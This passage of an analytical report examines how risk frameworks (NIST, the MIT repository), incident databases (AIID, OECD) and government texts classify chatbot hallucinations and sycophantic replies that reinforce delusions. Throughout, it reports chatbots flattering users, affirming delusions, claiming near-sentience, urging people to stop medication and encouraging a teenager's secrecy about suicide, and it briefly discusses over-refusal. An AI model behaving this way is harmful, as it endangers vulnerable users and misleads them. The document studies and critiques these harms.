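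Retrieval would have helped the lawyer but not the frightened man, whose chatbot already had its facts right. Greater accuracy still gives some protection against reinforcement. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, an instruction to be truthful more than halved the rise in belief. Shapira and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training on approval changes a model little when the model is already confident of the right answer. In the invented example above, a model that originally agreed with a false belief 1% of the time would do so only 7% of the time at $\beta = 10$, instead of 65%. This protection covers only beliefs the model can check.

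Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Because they define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, the penalty would also prevent errors. But applying it requires knowing that the belief is false. The frightened man and the woman whose former partner really does park outside could send the same message, and no penalty on agreement would be right for both. A better reply would take the fear seriously without confirming its cause, ask about sleep, and suggest talking to someone the user trusts.

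The April update shows that sycophancy can get worse without any obvious loss of accuracy, since OpenAI's automated tests still looked good. By contrast, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025, cited by Moore and colleagues) found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them both less reliable and more sycophantic. This is a problem for developers, who often respond to concerns about mental health by making models more empathetic. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would make ChatGPT more empathetic and more likely to refer people to crisis services.

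The tests can also reward conflicting behaviour. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty, but in the scripted conversations of Au Yeung and colleagues, a reply that neither confirms nor denies a delusion scores worse than one that challenges it. A developer who trained a model to abstain whenever it was unsure might therefore lower its hallucination rate without getting it to challenge a delusion.

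After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. Grouping them makes sense for that purpose if each has its own test. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The results from *DelusionEval* suggest that such tests need conversations of several hundred messages, which are expensive to run and very hard to anonymise.

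Moore and colleagues doubt that giving out a helpline number is enough for everyone, because many participants in the chat-log study went through repeated crises while using chatbots. They suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged conversations and join the chat. But of the 133 messages their labelling model flagged as violent, human reviewers confirmed only 82. Among ordinary users the share of false alarms would be higher, and responders would read the private conversations of people who were in no danger.

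Nobody has fully measured how much over-correction harms users who aren't delusional. In DelusionEval, 5.4% of replies were refusals and another 6.5% carried disclaimers, so the models rarely avoided bad behaviour by refusing to answer. But every excerpt came from someone who had been harmed, so the test can't measure how often the same models lecture a novelist or treat a justified fear as a symptom. Developers also have commercial reasons not to make a chatbot too cold. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025, after the stricter safeguards in GPT-5.

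Moore and colleagues would go further and stop general-purpose chatbots from expressing any romantic or platonic attachment. They accept that this could interfere with harmless uses such as writing fiction, but point out that one of their participants began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

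## How two risk lists place them: the NIST profile and the MIT repository

Developers can only test for harms they have thought of, and published lists of AI risks help them avoid overlooking any. Two such lists, one from the US government and one from researchers led by a group at MIT, separate false statements from unhealthy reliance on chatbots. But neither has a category that fits a truthful reply that strengthens a delusion well, and neither makes clear whether the developer or the user should prevent that harm.

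### Two categories in the NIST profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the generative AI profile, lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST published it in July 2024, a year before the term "AI psychosis" spread. The profile is voluntary, and people still use it. In March 2026, Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matched it against a catalogue of security controls.

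One of the 12 risks is Confabulation, which NIST defines to include false content, output that departs from the user's prompt, and output that contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the conversation. Another is Human-AI Configuration, which covers interactions that lead people to anthropomorphise a system, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. This category also includes algorithmic aversion, where people avoid a system that would have helped them.

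A single case can fall into more than one of these categories. NIST labels each risk by its outcome, its object or its source, so its list contains both things that models do and things that happen to people. It also notes that automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, can make confabulation more dangerous. The lawyer who files an invented ruling without looking it up is an example of both automation bias and confabulation.

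A chatbot that claims to be human also falls into both categories. NIST puts the false claim under Confabulation and the user's belief in it under Human-AI Configuration. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it was closer to sentience with him than it had ever been. That claim would fall under Confabulation, and any belief he formed as a result would fall under Human-AI Configuration. This division is sensible because two people can read the same sentence and only one of them believe it.

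The division works less well for sycophancy, which is a behaviour of the model but has no category in the profile. The reply to the frightened man contained no false statement, so it is hard to call confabulation. He has become more convinced that a grey car is watching him, but he hasn't mistaken the chatbot for a person or grown attached to it, so Human-AI Configuration doesn't fit well either. A risk manager would probably still choose that category as the nearest match, and the record would then describe the man's relationship with the chatbot instead of what the chatbot wrote.

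### Who should act

NIST follows its list with suggested actions and tags each one with the risks it addresses. It tags 18 actions with Confabulation and more than 50 with Human-AI Configuration, so it does address the human side. But the actions under the two tags differ in kind, as these examples show.

| Suggested action | Tagged Confabulation | Tagged Human-AI Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Set minimum performance thresholds for approving a release | Yes | No |
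| Retrain or withdraw models that perform outside set limits | Yes | No |
| Verify the sources and citations in a system's output | Yes | No |
| Consider telling users that they are dealing with AI | No | Yes |
| Document human images and mentions of feelings in the interface | No | Yes |
| Check through user testing that the instructions are adequate | No | Yes |
| Involve users in tests that cover situations such as crises | No | Yes |
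| Evaluate performance in real-world scenarios | Yes | Yes |

The actions for Confabulation mostly involve measuring a model and changing it if the results are bad. Those for Human-AI Configuration tend to involve informing users and collecting their views, though there are exceptions, such as using reports of problematic content when updating a system. Still, a company that followed the tags literally could set a release threshold for false statements and none for delusion reinforcement. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI had tests for hallucination but none for sycophancy, though nothing suggests that the profile was the reason.

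Users' views are also a poor guide to sycophancy. One action for Human-AI Configuration is to consider using sentiment analysis to estimate users' satisfaction from their comments. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew might well have scored highly on this measure. The tests involving crises would have been more useful.

The tags also have gaps. In one action, NIST advises organisations to consider psychological effects, including emotional entanglement, when they decide how risky a system is. NIST didn't tag this action Human-AI Configuration, so anyone who filters the list by that tag will miss it. This looks like an oversight, because the action also mentions untruthful output but lacks the Confabulation tag.

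In its main text, NIST lists the model itself, human behaviour, and interactions between a human and an AI system among the sources of risk. A larger problem is that a footnote offering one possible way to group the 12 risks has no group for interactions. It puts Confabulation under technical or model risks, and Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", along with hacking and help with weapons.

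Taken literally, this makes emotional entanglement something the user does wrong. The usual remedies for misuse are rules, monitoring and bans, none of which would help a lonely person who has grown attached to a chatbot. OpenAI reasoned similarly after the bromide poisoning, when a spokesperson pointed to terms of use that the patient had supposedly broken.

NIST took the grouping partly from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report. The three groups are malfunction, malicious use and systemic risks (risks to society as a whole). A harm that develops between one person and one chatbot doesn't fit any of them well. NIST listed Data Privacy in all three groups and could have listed Human-AI Configuration in more than one.

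The footnote deserves limited weight because NIST presents its grouping as optional, warns that some risks cut across it, and doesn't base any suggested actions on it. Elsewhere in the profile, "misuse" includes behaviour that isn't adversarial. But an organisation that wants three headings instead of 12 may well adopt the grouping, which would put attachment to a chatbot under malicious use.

NIST avoids this problem in an appendix, where it defines an AI incident by the resulting harm. An event counts if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, even indirectly, to a harm such as damage to someone's mental health. The frightened man's case would qualify whether the chatbot had malfunctioned or he had misused it.

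### The MIT repository's two taxonomies

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists. They wanted to address jingle-jangle fallacies, the psychologists' term for using one name for different things or different names for one thing. "AI psychosis" is one name for different things when some people use it for a patient's symptoms and others for a machine's erratic behaviour.

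Some of the lists classified risks by cause and others by the resulting harm. Slattery and colleagues found it difficult to combine these approaches in a single scheme, so they built two. Their causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

| Question | Possible answers and their share of the risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | An AI system (42%), humans (38%), other (21%) |
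| Intent: is the risk an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional (35%), unintentional (35%), other (about 30%) |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment (13%), after deployment (62%), other (25%) |

The lawyer's invented ruling is easy to classify because an AI system caused it, unintentionally, after deployment. The frightened man's case is much harder. The chatbot wrote the reply, but people had trained it to please its users, and he himself kept watching the street. The training came before deployment and the conversation after it. The most accurate answers are probably "other", "unintentional" and "other", which give almost no information about how he came to harm.

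"Other" also has two meanings as an answer to the entity question. It can mean that a risk arises from interaction between humans and AI, or that its cause is ambiguous or missing in the original list. The 21% therefore can't show how many of the lists recognise interaction as a cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme simplifies such cases and report that existing lists rarely explain interaction effects explicitly.

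Part of the reason may be that the scheme is adapted from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of how AI systems might become dangerous, for example through deliberate design or self-improvement. That taxonomy traces danger to a source inside or outside the machine, which is less useful when the harm builds up over a conversation.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. False statements by a model belong in "False or misleading information", and emotional dependence belongs in "Overreliance and unsafe use". Slattery and colleagues describe this taxonomy as a classification by effects, but both subdomains are closer to mechanisms. False information is an output and overreliance is a way of using a system, but both could have the same effect on a person. The man with bromide poisoning might belong in either subdomain, depending on what ChatGPT told him.

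A third subdomain comes closest to describing a chatbot that selects facts to suit its user. It covers "filter bubbles", in which people see only what matches their existing beliefs. But its description refers to personalised misinformation, so it wouldn't cover the factual sycophant that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

The description of "Overreliance and unsafe use" also combines several causes. Users may anthropomorphise a system or trust it too much, malicious actors may exploit that trust, and someone may use AI inappropriately in a medical emergency. The description omits developers who train a system in ways that encourage attachment.

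The coders recorded the cause of each risk as the original document presented it. If one document warned that "users become dependent on chatbots" and another that "chatbots foster dependence", the coders could attribute the same harm to humans in the first and to AI in the second. The shares of 42% and 38% therefore measure how people write about AI risks and are weak evidence of what causes harm.

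Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use these attributions to choose remedies, requiring training for risks that humans cause and setting technical standards for risks that AI systems cause. Whether a regulator tries to reduce dependence on chatbots by educating users or by changing the product could then depend on the wording of a source document. The evidence so far favours changing the product. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*, while the warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tried had little effect, although a banner is a weak form of training.

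### A list built from complaints

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) started from users' complaints instead of experts' lists. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harms from AI or worries about it. The model then extracted short descriptions of the problems, merged similar ones and organised the most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers told it to define each subcategory by its mechanism, impact and boundary with neighbouring subcategories.

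Two of the 12 categories roughly correspond to model errors and user-side harms:

| Category | Subcategory | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and inaccuracies | Failure to follow instructions | 32,427 |
| | Factual hallucinations | 28,238 |
| | Faulty code | 23,689 |
| | Calculation errors | 9,124 |
| Psychological distress | Anxiety about AI | 40,959 |
| | Addiction and over-reliance | 19,100 |
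| | Grief over a lost AI companion | 8,477 |
| | Severe mental health crises and self-harm | 5,393 |

The last subcategory covers unsafe replies that encourage suicidal thoughts, severe delusions or psychosis through "unmonitored emotional validation". A reply can validate a delusion without stating anything false, and the definition attributes the harm to the replies, not to misuse by the user. This list therefore fits the frightened man better than either of the expert lists, although it groups him with suicidal people, who may need quite different help.

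The number of posts is a poor guide to how common each harm is, and it probably understates delusions compared with factual errors. A programmer can discover within minutes that a model's code doesn't run, but people with a delusion rarely know they have one. Brooks spent three weeks believing he had made a great discovery, so he would have had little reason to complain about ChatGPT then. Relatives could report such cases, but more than 70% of the posts describe harm to the person writing.

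The category of psychological distress is also broader than user-side harm. About half of its posts express anxiety about matters such as job losses and the future of society, which people can feel without using a chatbot. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the posts that the model had identified as describing AI harms and found that about 30% did not. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American.

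The expert lists that Rowe and colleagues reviewed had no direct equivalent for grief over a lost AI companion. Posts about this grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. In scripted tests, GPT-4o confirmed delusions more than GPT-5 did, so replacing it probably reduced one user-side harm while causing another. No test of factual accuracy would have detected either harm.

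The researchers also compared their categories with MIT's 24 subdomains and judged that the categories fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including environmental harm. They matched the subcategory that contains delusions to both "Exposure to toxic content", which is about what an AI system shows people, and "Overreliance and unsafe use", which is about how people use it.

### When overlap does damage

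The best defence of these lists is that they are reminders of what to look for, not theories of how harm happens. Slattery and colleagues recommend using their 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a product's design, and they accept that the domains overlap. Discussing the same harm twice takes a team a little extra time, but a gap in the checklist may mean that nobody discusses a harm at all. Strictly separate categories would also force the list's designers to settle disputed questions about cause first. The defence succeeds when the lists are used this way, and their weak coverage of truthful but harmful replies is a more serious fault than their overlaps.

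The overlap between MIT's domains becomes a problem when people count cases, because the coders placed each risk in only its most relevant subdomain. A risk like the one Brooks faced involves both false information and unhealthy trust, so two careful coders could place it differently, and the totals would depend on who did the coding. Only one person coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would agree. The same problem arises when incident databases use MIT's categories to code real events.

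Rowe and colleagues avoided this by allowing several labels for each post, with an average of about 1.6. The category percentages therefore add up to more than 100%, but a post about both invented facts and a mental health crisis can appear under both headings. The researchers don't report how many posts carry both labels. Counting them would give a rough idea of how often people experience the two problems together, which neither hospital records nor the MIT repository can provide.

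Categories can also do damage when an organisation uses them to divide up work. If a company assigns Confabulation to its engineers and Human-AI Configuration to the staff who write its user guides, both teams would take up a case like Brooks's. But the frightened man's case would go only to the guide writers, although the agreeable reply came from the model's training, which only the engineers could change.

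Merging the two categories would create a different risk, because progress on false statements could hide a lack of progress on flattery. In *DelusionEval*, for example, false claims fell much more steeply between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 than affirmation of the user did. A company that reported a single "reliability" score could raise it substantially by reducing invented facts, even if its model remained almost as likely to agree with users.

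## How incident databases code the two

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, labels incidents with MIT's risk categories. It files the man who took bromide under false information and Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, under overreliance. Neither label shows that both men lost touch with reality, so a search by category will not find the two cases together.

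### Four entries in the AI Incident Database

Members of the public submit news stories and other documents, and the database's editors combine those about the same event into one entry. A language model assigns the MIT labels.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* covers Torres and several other people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced between March and June 2025. Torres reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and isolate himself. Police reportedly killed another user, Alexander Taylor, who had asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. The entry also includes an arrest for domestic violence, several involuntary psychiatric commitments, and chatbots telling users to stop taking their medication.

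The database's *Incident 1253* concerns OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. *Incident 1166* is the bromide poisoning. *Incident 541* is the New York lawsuit Mata v. Avianca, in which a lawyer presented rulings that ChatGPT had invented. Besides a title, a description and the editors' names, the entries contain these fields:

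| Field | 1106: reinforced delusions | 1253: OpenAI's estimate | 1166: bromide poisoning | 541: invented rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 13 June 2025 | 27 October 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 4 May 2023 |
| Reports attached | 4 | 4 | 5 | 58 |
| Alleged developer or deployer | OpenAI, Microsoft and several products | OpenAI and other chatbot developers | OpenAI and ChatGPT | OpenAI as developer, two lawyers as deployers |
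| Alleged system | ChatGPT, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Copilot, therapy chatbots | ChatGPT, chatbots, large language models | ChatGPT | None listed |
| Allegedly harmed | Torres, Taylor, two people with surnames withheld, groups of users | ChatGPT users and vulnerable groups | The patient and ChatGPT users | The two lawyers and their client |
| Risk domain | Human-computer interaction | Human-computer interaction | Misinformation | Misinformation |
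| Risk subdomain | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use | False or misleading information | False or misleading information |
| Entity (main cause) | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |

The bromide poisoning and the invented rulings have identical MIT labels, although the first put a man in hospital for three weeks and the second ended in a fine. No field records what happened to the person, whether the chatbot's statements were false, whether a transcript exists, or whether the person was already ill. The descriptions contain some of this information, but nobody can reliably filter or count entries by it.

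Some labels also go further than the evidence. Nobody can confirm the label "false" without the bromide patient's chat log. "Misleading" is easier to defend, since he apparently received no warning. For OpenAI's estimate, the entity field lists AI as the main cause, but OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell for any reason. That label better fits the news reports attached to the entry, in which families blame ChatGPT.

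The entry on delusions is labelled "Overreliance and unsafe use", which mainly describes something users do, but its entity field names the AI. "Other" might have been a better answer in that field, since it can cover harm from interaction. But the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows "other" for only 8 of 988 classified incidents (0.8%), compared with 21% of the risks in MIT's own repository. The difference may arise because news reports are clearer than risk lists about who did what, and the language model may also tend to choose a definite answer. The timing field is even less informative, since 97% of the incidents are "post-deployment".

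It is also unclear what one entry stands for. The estimate, which covers hundreds of thousands of people a week, has one entry. Torres shares an entry with several others, while a man whose theory of faster-than-light travel ChatGPT reportedly validated has his own. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when one incident ends and how a database should count harm from a single model to many people.

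The bromide entry carries the date the doctors published their report, so a count by year would put the man's poisoning in 2025. According to an editor's note, he was in hospital in 2024.

### Which schemes record mechanism and which record outcome

The AI Incident Database also hosts other classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues consider this variety useful because some schemes classify incidents by cause and others by harm. But they report that no scheme covers the whole database.

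The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme records how an incident happened: what the system was for, what technology it used and which technical failure contributed to the harm. The annotator marks each answer "known" if it is almost certain and "potential" if it is only probable, and can attach the passage that supports it. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows 36 incidents with "misinformation generation hazard" as a known failure, a label that would suit an invented ruling. None of the five most common failures describes a system that agrees with its user too readily. The scheme has also been applied to few chatbot incidents. Chatbots are the known purpose of the system in 18 incidents, compared with 37 for self-driving vehicles.

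The harm framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mainly records outcomes. It requires that someone experienced a harm directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Tangible harm, such as an injury, is observable and verifiable. Intangible harm either cannot be observed directly or has no material or physical effect. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators classify each incident independently and colleagues review their work. This takes time, which may be why only 214 incidents had been classified this way when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared.

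Under this framework, bromide poisoning is clearly a tangible harm to health. The frightened man's firmer belief about the grey car would probably be intangible, at least until he ended up in hospital. His case might not qualify at all, because it would be hard to link the chatbot's reply directly to a fear he already had.

MIT's causal labels record mechanism. Sidhu and colleagues group its domain labels with the harm schemes, but the two subdomains in the table above are closer to mechanisms. A separate project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, records outcomes for the same incidents. It distinguishes ten types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, and scores the impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These scores also come from a language model. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that researchers have spot-checked the classifications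 but not yet completed a systematic validation.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers the scheme that best fits a harmful reply that contains no false statement. She derived six mechanisms from incidents in the database: harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm. In integration harm, a system works as intended but causes harm because of where someone uses it. Her examples include a Starbucks scheduling program that predicted customer numbers and left staff with unpredictable hours.

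The reply about doorbell cameras might be integration harm, since its facts were right and the frightened man had no bad intentions. Someone who considers sycophancy a malfunction would call the reply an AI failure. Hoffmann allows one incident to have several mechanisms, so the lawyer's case could be both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight.

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism. This doesn't show that failures cause most harm from AI. The database depends on journalists, and she suspects that they underreport integration harm because it is less spectacular. She also notes that damage to relationships from AI companions is rarely a single event, so an incident database will mostly miss it.

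| Scheme | What it records | Mechanism or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Purpose, technology and technical failure | Mechanism |
| CSET harm framework | Who came to harm, how, and the link to an AI system | Mainly outcome |
| MIT causal labels | Main cause, intent and timing | Mechanism |
| MIT domain labels | Seven areas of risk | A mixture |
| MIT tracker scores | Type and severity of harm | Outcome |
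| Hoffmann's six mechanisms | How use of the system led to harm | Mechanism |

### The OECD monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the more automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor starts with a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o then classifies each remaining event as an incident, which involves actual harm, or a hazard, which involves potential harm. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the summary and fills in the fields, using up to three articles.

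GPT-4o therefore classifies news about harms that often involved GPT-4o itself. Sorting articles is a very different task from answering a distressed user, and nothing indicates that the overlap has distorted the results.

Three of the OECD monitor's entries show how it handles delusions. *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* combines two unrelated cases. In one, a technology executive in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT validated his paranoid beliefs. In the other, a teenager died by suicide after ChatGPT described methods and encouraged secrecy. *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* covers psychiatrists' reports of at least 12 hospitalisations and one death. *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* is based on news coverage of research at MIT and Stanford.

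| Field | Two cases with deaths | Psychiatrists' reports | Research on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm types | Death, psychological | Death, psychological | Death, psychological |
| Affected groups | Consumers, general public, children | Consumers | Consumers |
| Industry | General or personal use | Healthcare; media and marketing | General or personal use |
| AI principles at stake | Safety, wellbeing, robustness, transparency, accountability | The same five, plus autonomy and human rights | Safety, wellbeing |
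| System's task | Chatbot, content generation | Chatbot, content generation | Chatbot, content generation |
| AI's role, in the main reasoning | Indirect but "pivotal" | "Indirect but pivotal" | "Directly led to" harm |

All three count as incidents. Unlike the MIT labels, these fields record the type of harm, but none records how the harm came about. The only explanation of that is in the automatically written reasoning, which is inconsistent. It describes AI's role as direct in the research entry, which has no identified victim, but as indirect in the entries about actual patients and deaths.

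The research entry is the hardest to justify as an incident. The MIT study appears to be the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which the users who spiralled were computer models. Under the OECD's definitions, evidence that chatbots could do harm describes a hazard. The summary also mentions suicides, which gives the "incident" label some basis, but the research didn't identify those deaths and other entries may already cover them.

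In the entry that combines two cases, the reasoning for one of the six articles states that ChatGPT's behaviour towards the teenager "constitutes a malfunction or misuse". The OECD's definition covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so the classifier didn't need to choose between them. Someone trying to prevent another death would need to know which it was, because a malfunction calls for a change to the model and misuse suggests a restriction on the user. The reasoning for another article in the entry is more helpful because it attributes the executive's worsening state partly to ChatGPT's memory and its tendency not to contradict him.

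The word "misuse" also appears in entries about false statements. OECD's *Utah Lawyer Sanctioned for AI-Generated False Legal Citations* (2025) describes a brief containing a case that ChatGPT had invented, and its summary mentions concerns about "the misuse of AI in legal filings". The summary of OECD's *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident* (2023), which concerns the invented rulings in Mata v. Avianca, doesn't use the word. The two lawyers made much the same mistake, and the model errors were of the same kind. A search for "misuse" would therefore return the Utah case and a teenager's suicide but miss Mata v. Avianca.

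The monitor can also count the same events repeatedly. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A story about delusions can return to the news months later because of a lawsuit, a study or a long magazine feature. An August 2025 entry, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), covers Allan Brooks. Four months later, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) summarised "dozens of cases". In May 2026, OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026) described "several users" with delusions, depression and broken families. Neither later summary names any patients, so readers can't tell how many of these people the monitor had already counted.

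### From 8 entries to 77

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US incidents in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold increase. After they removed duplicates and entries that combined many stories into one narrative, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. With numbers that small, the difference could easily be chance.

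Even a list without duplicates wouldn't give a rate. The number of entries $N$ is roughly a product of four things:

$$N = E \times h \times r \times d ,$$

where $E$ is exposure (here, the number of conversations about suicide or self-harm), $h$ is the share of those conversations that end in harm, $r$ is the share of harms that reach the news, and $d$ is the average number of entries for each reported case. Mengesha and colleagues discuss the first three, and their clean-up shows that $d$ can be large. A person who reads the jump from 8 to 77 as a sign that chatbots became more dangerous assumes that only $h$ changed. But chatbot use grew rapidly in 2025, and so did press interest in these cases.

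The researchers tried to estimate $h$ without counting entries, using the number of chatbot users and figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By this estimate, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds.

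These estimates are rough. OpenAI measured bad responses in conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, which probably makes the shares too high, and the researchers applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot. With uncertainty included, their method gives a 58.6% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 31.6% chance that the data support no classification. The estimate counts bad replies rather than injuries, so it can't show whether deaths per user fell.

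The same search on the AI Incident Database returned 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some entries describe many people, so a language model estimated how many instances of harm each one contained. By that estimate, the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of that increase, and one of them is about OpenAI's estimate of users in distress.

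### One cause for each event

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Human coders gave each incident separate codes for the harm and for the "failure mode", meaning how the system, or the people and institutions around it, failed. In one incident, a 14-year-old died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The harm is coded as "loss of life" and the failure mode as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can end this way without any single message crossing a safety threshold.

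This is a clear improvement on a single label. But coders assign each incident only the failure mode most closely connected to the harm. If the chatbot in a case like Brooks's both invents evidence and hints that it is becoming sentient, they must choose one. They judged hallucination the closest in 47 incidents and overreliance or anthropomorphic design the closest in 146, but these counts don't measure how often each failure was present. If chatbots also made false claims in a third of the 146 incidents, hallucination would be present in about 96, twice the published number.

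The label "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design" also combines something a user does with something a developer does. Jiao and colleagues place it among human, organisational and deployment failures, which account for 779 incidents, compared with 196 for failures of model behaviour. They conclude that harm to children is associated with deployment, governance and misuse more often than with defects in models. But a chatbot's claims to have feelings can come from its training as well as from product design. If all 146 incidents under this label were counted as failures of model behaviour instead, the totals would be 633 and 342, which would still support the conclusion, but by a much smaller margin.

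The coders also agreed somewhat less about causes than about harms. Their agreement was 0.67 for failure modes and 0.73 for harm categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

### How a merged count can mislead

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, January 2026) reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell during 2025, while incidents of human-computer interaction, including "ChatGPT psychosis", rose. The figures came from the AI Incident Database, with MIT's labels. If the database had put both kinds of incident in one category, the figures would not have shown these opposite trends.

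A merged count can go badly wrong. Suppose a government office counts every report of a chatbot giving a false or harmful answer as a "hallucination incident", and the number of chatbot users rises from 100 million to 200 million.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries about invented sources | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Entries about reinforced delusions | 10 | 45 | +350% |
| All "hallucination incidents" | 70 | 85 | +21% |
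| Different people in the delusion entries | 8 | 12 | +50% |
| The same people per 100 million users | 8 | 6 | −25% |

Reports of invented sources fell by a third, but reports of delusions rose enough to increase the combined total by 21%. The office announces that hallucinations are up by 21% and pays for better fact-checking tools, which may do little to prevent delusions.

Separate categories would correct that mistake, but the office would then announce that delusion cases had more than quadrupled, when the number of people affected had risen by half and the rate per user had fallen. Whatever categories it chose, the office would still need to remove duplicates and estimate exposure. Even the fall in the rate might not be real, because calculating it assumes that journalists found the same share of cases in both years.

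Splitting the count also leaves fewer incidents in each group, so each labelling decision has a larger effect on the totals. Of the 988 incidents on the database's MIT page, 948 belong to the five most common domains, leaving only about 40 in the other two, which include human-computer interaction. If the language model had labelled the bromide case and a few others like it as unsafe use, the 2025 count of such incidents would have been noticeably higher, even though the events were the same. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention. The wording of the coverage could also affect the count, because the language model assigns labels based on the articles. Once "AI psychosis" had become a familiar phrase, a journalist might have used it for a conversation that an earlier article would have described as bad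 advice.

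## Three government texts: a state letter, a California law and the EU AI Act

Companies may have to act on a government's definitions, unlike the labels in an incident database. In December 2025, a group of US attorneys general used the term "delusional output" for both factual errors and replies that encourage delusions. California's laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate how a chatbot treats its user and contain no general duty of accuracy. The EU's AI Act has separate rules on accuracy and manipulation, but many conversations with ordinary chatbots probably fall outside both.

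### What the attorneys general mean by "delusional"

US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, demanding action against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and better protection for children. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies that break the state's consumer laws. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out that such letters have no legal force. They do put companies on notice, which can help a state in a later lawsuit.

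The letter defines its two main terms in footnotes. A model is sycophantic when it "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for instance by flattering users or urging impulsive actions. Delusional output is a broad category that covers anything "false or likely to mislead the user", including anthropomorphic output.

| Output | Is it "delusional output"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date for a treaty | Yes | It is false |
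| An invented court ruling | Yes | It is false |
| "I'm alive, and I missed you today" | Yes | The definition includes anthropomorphic output |
| The reply to the frightened man about cameras and number plates | Unclear | It contains no false statement, but it may mislead him |

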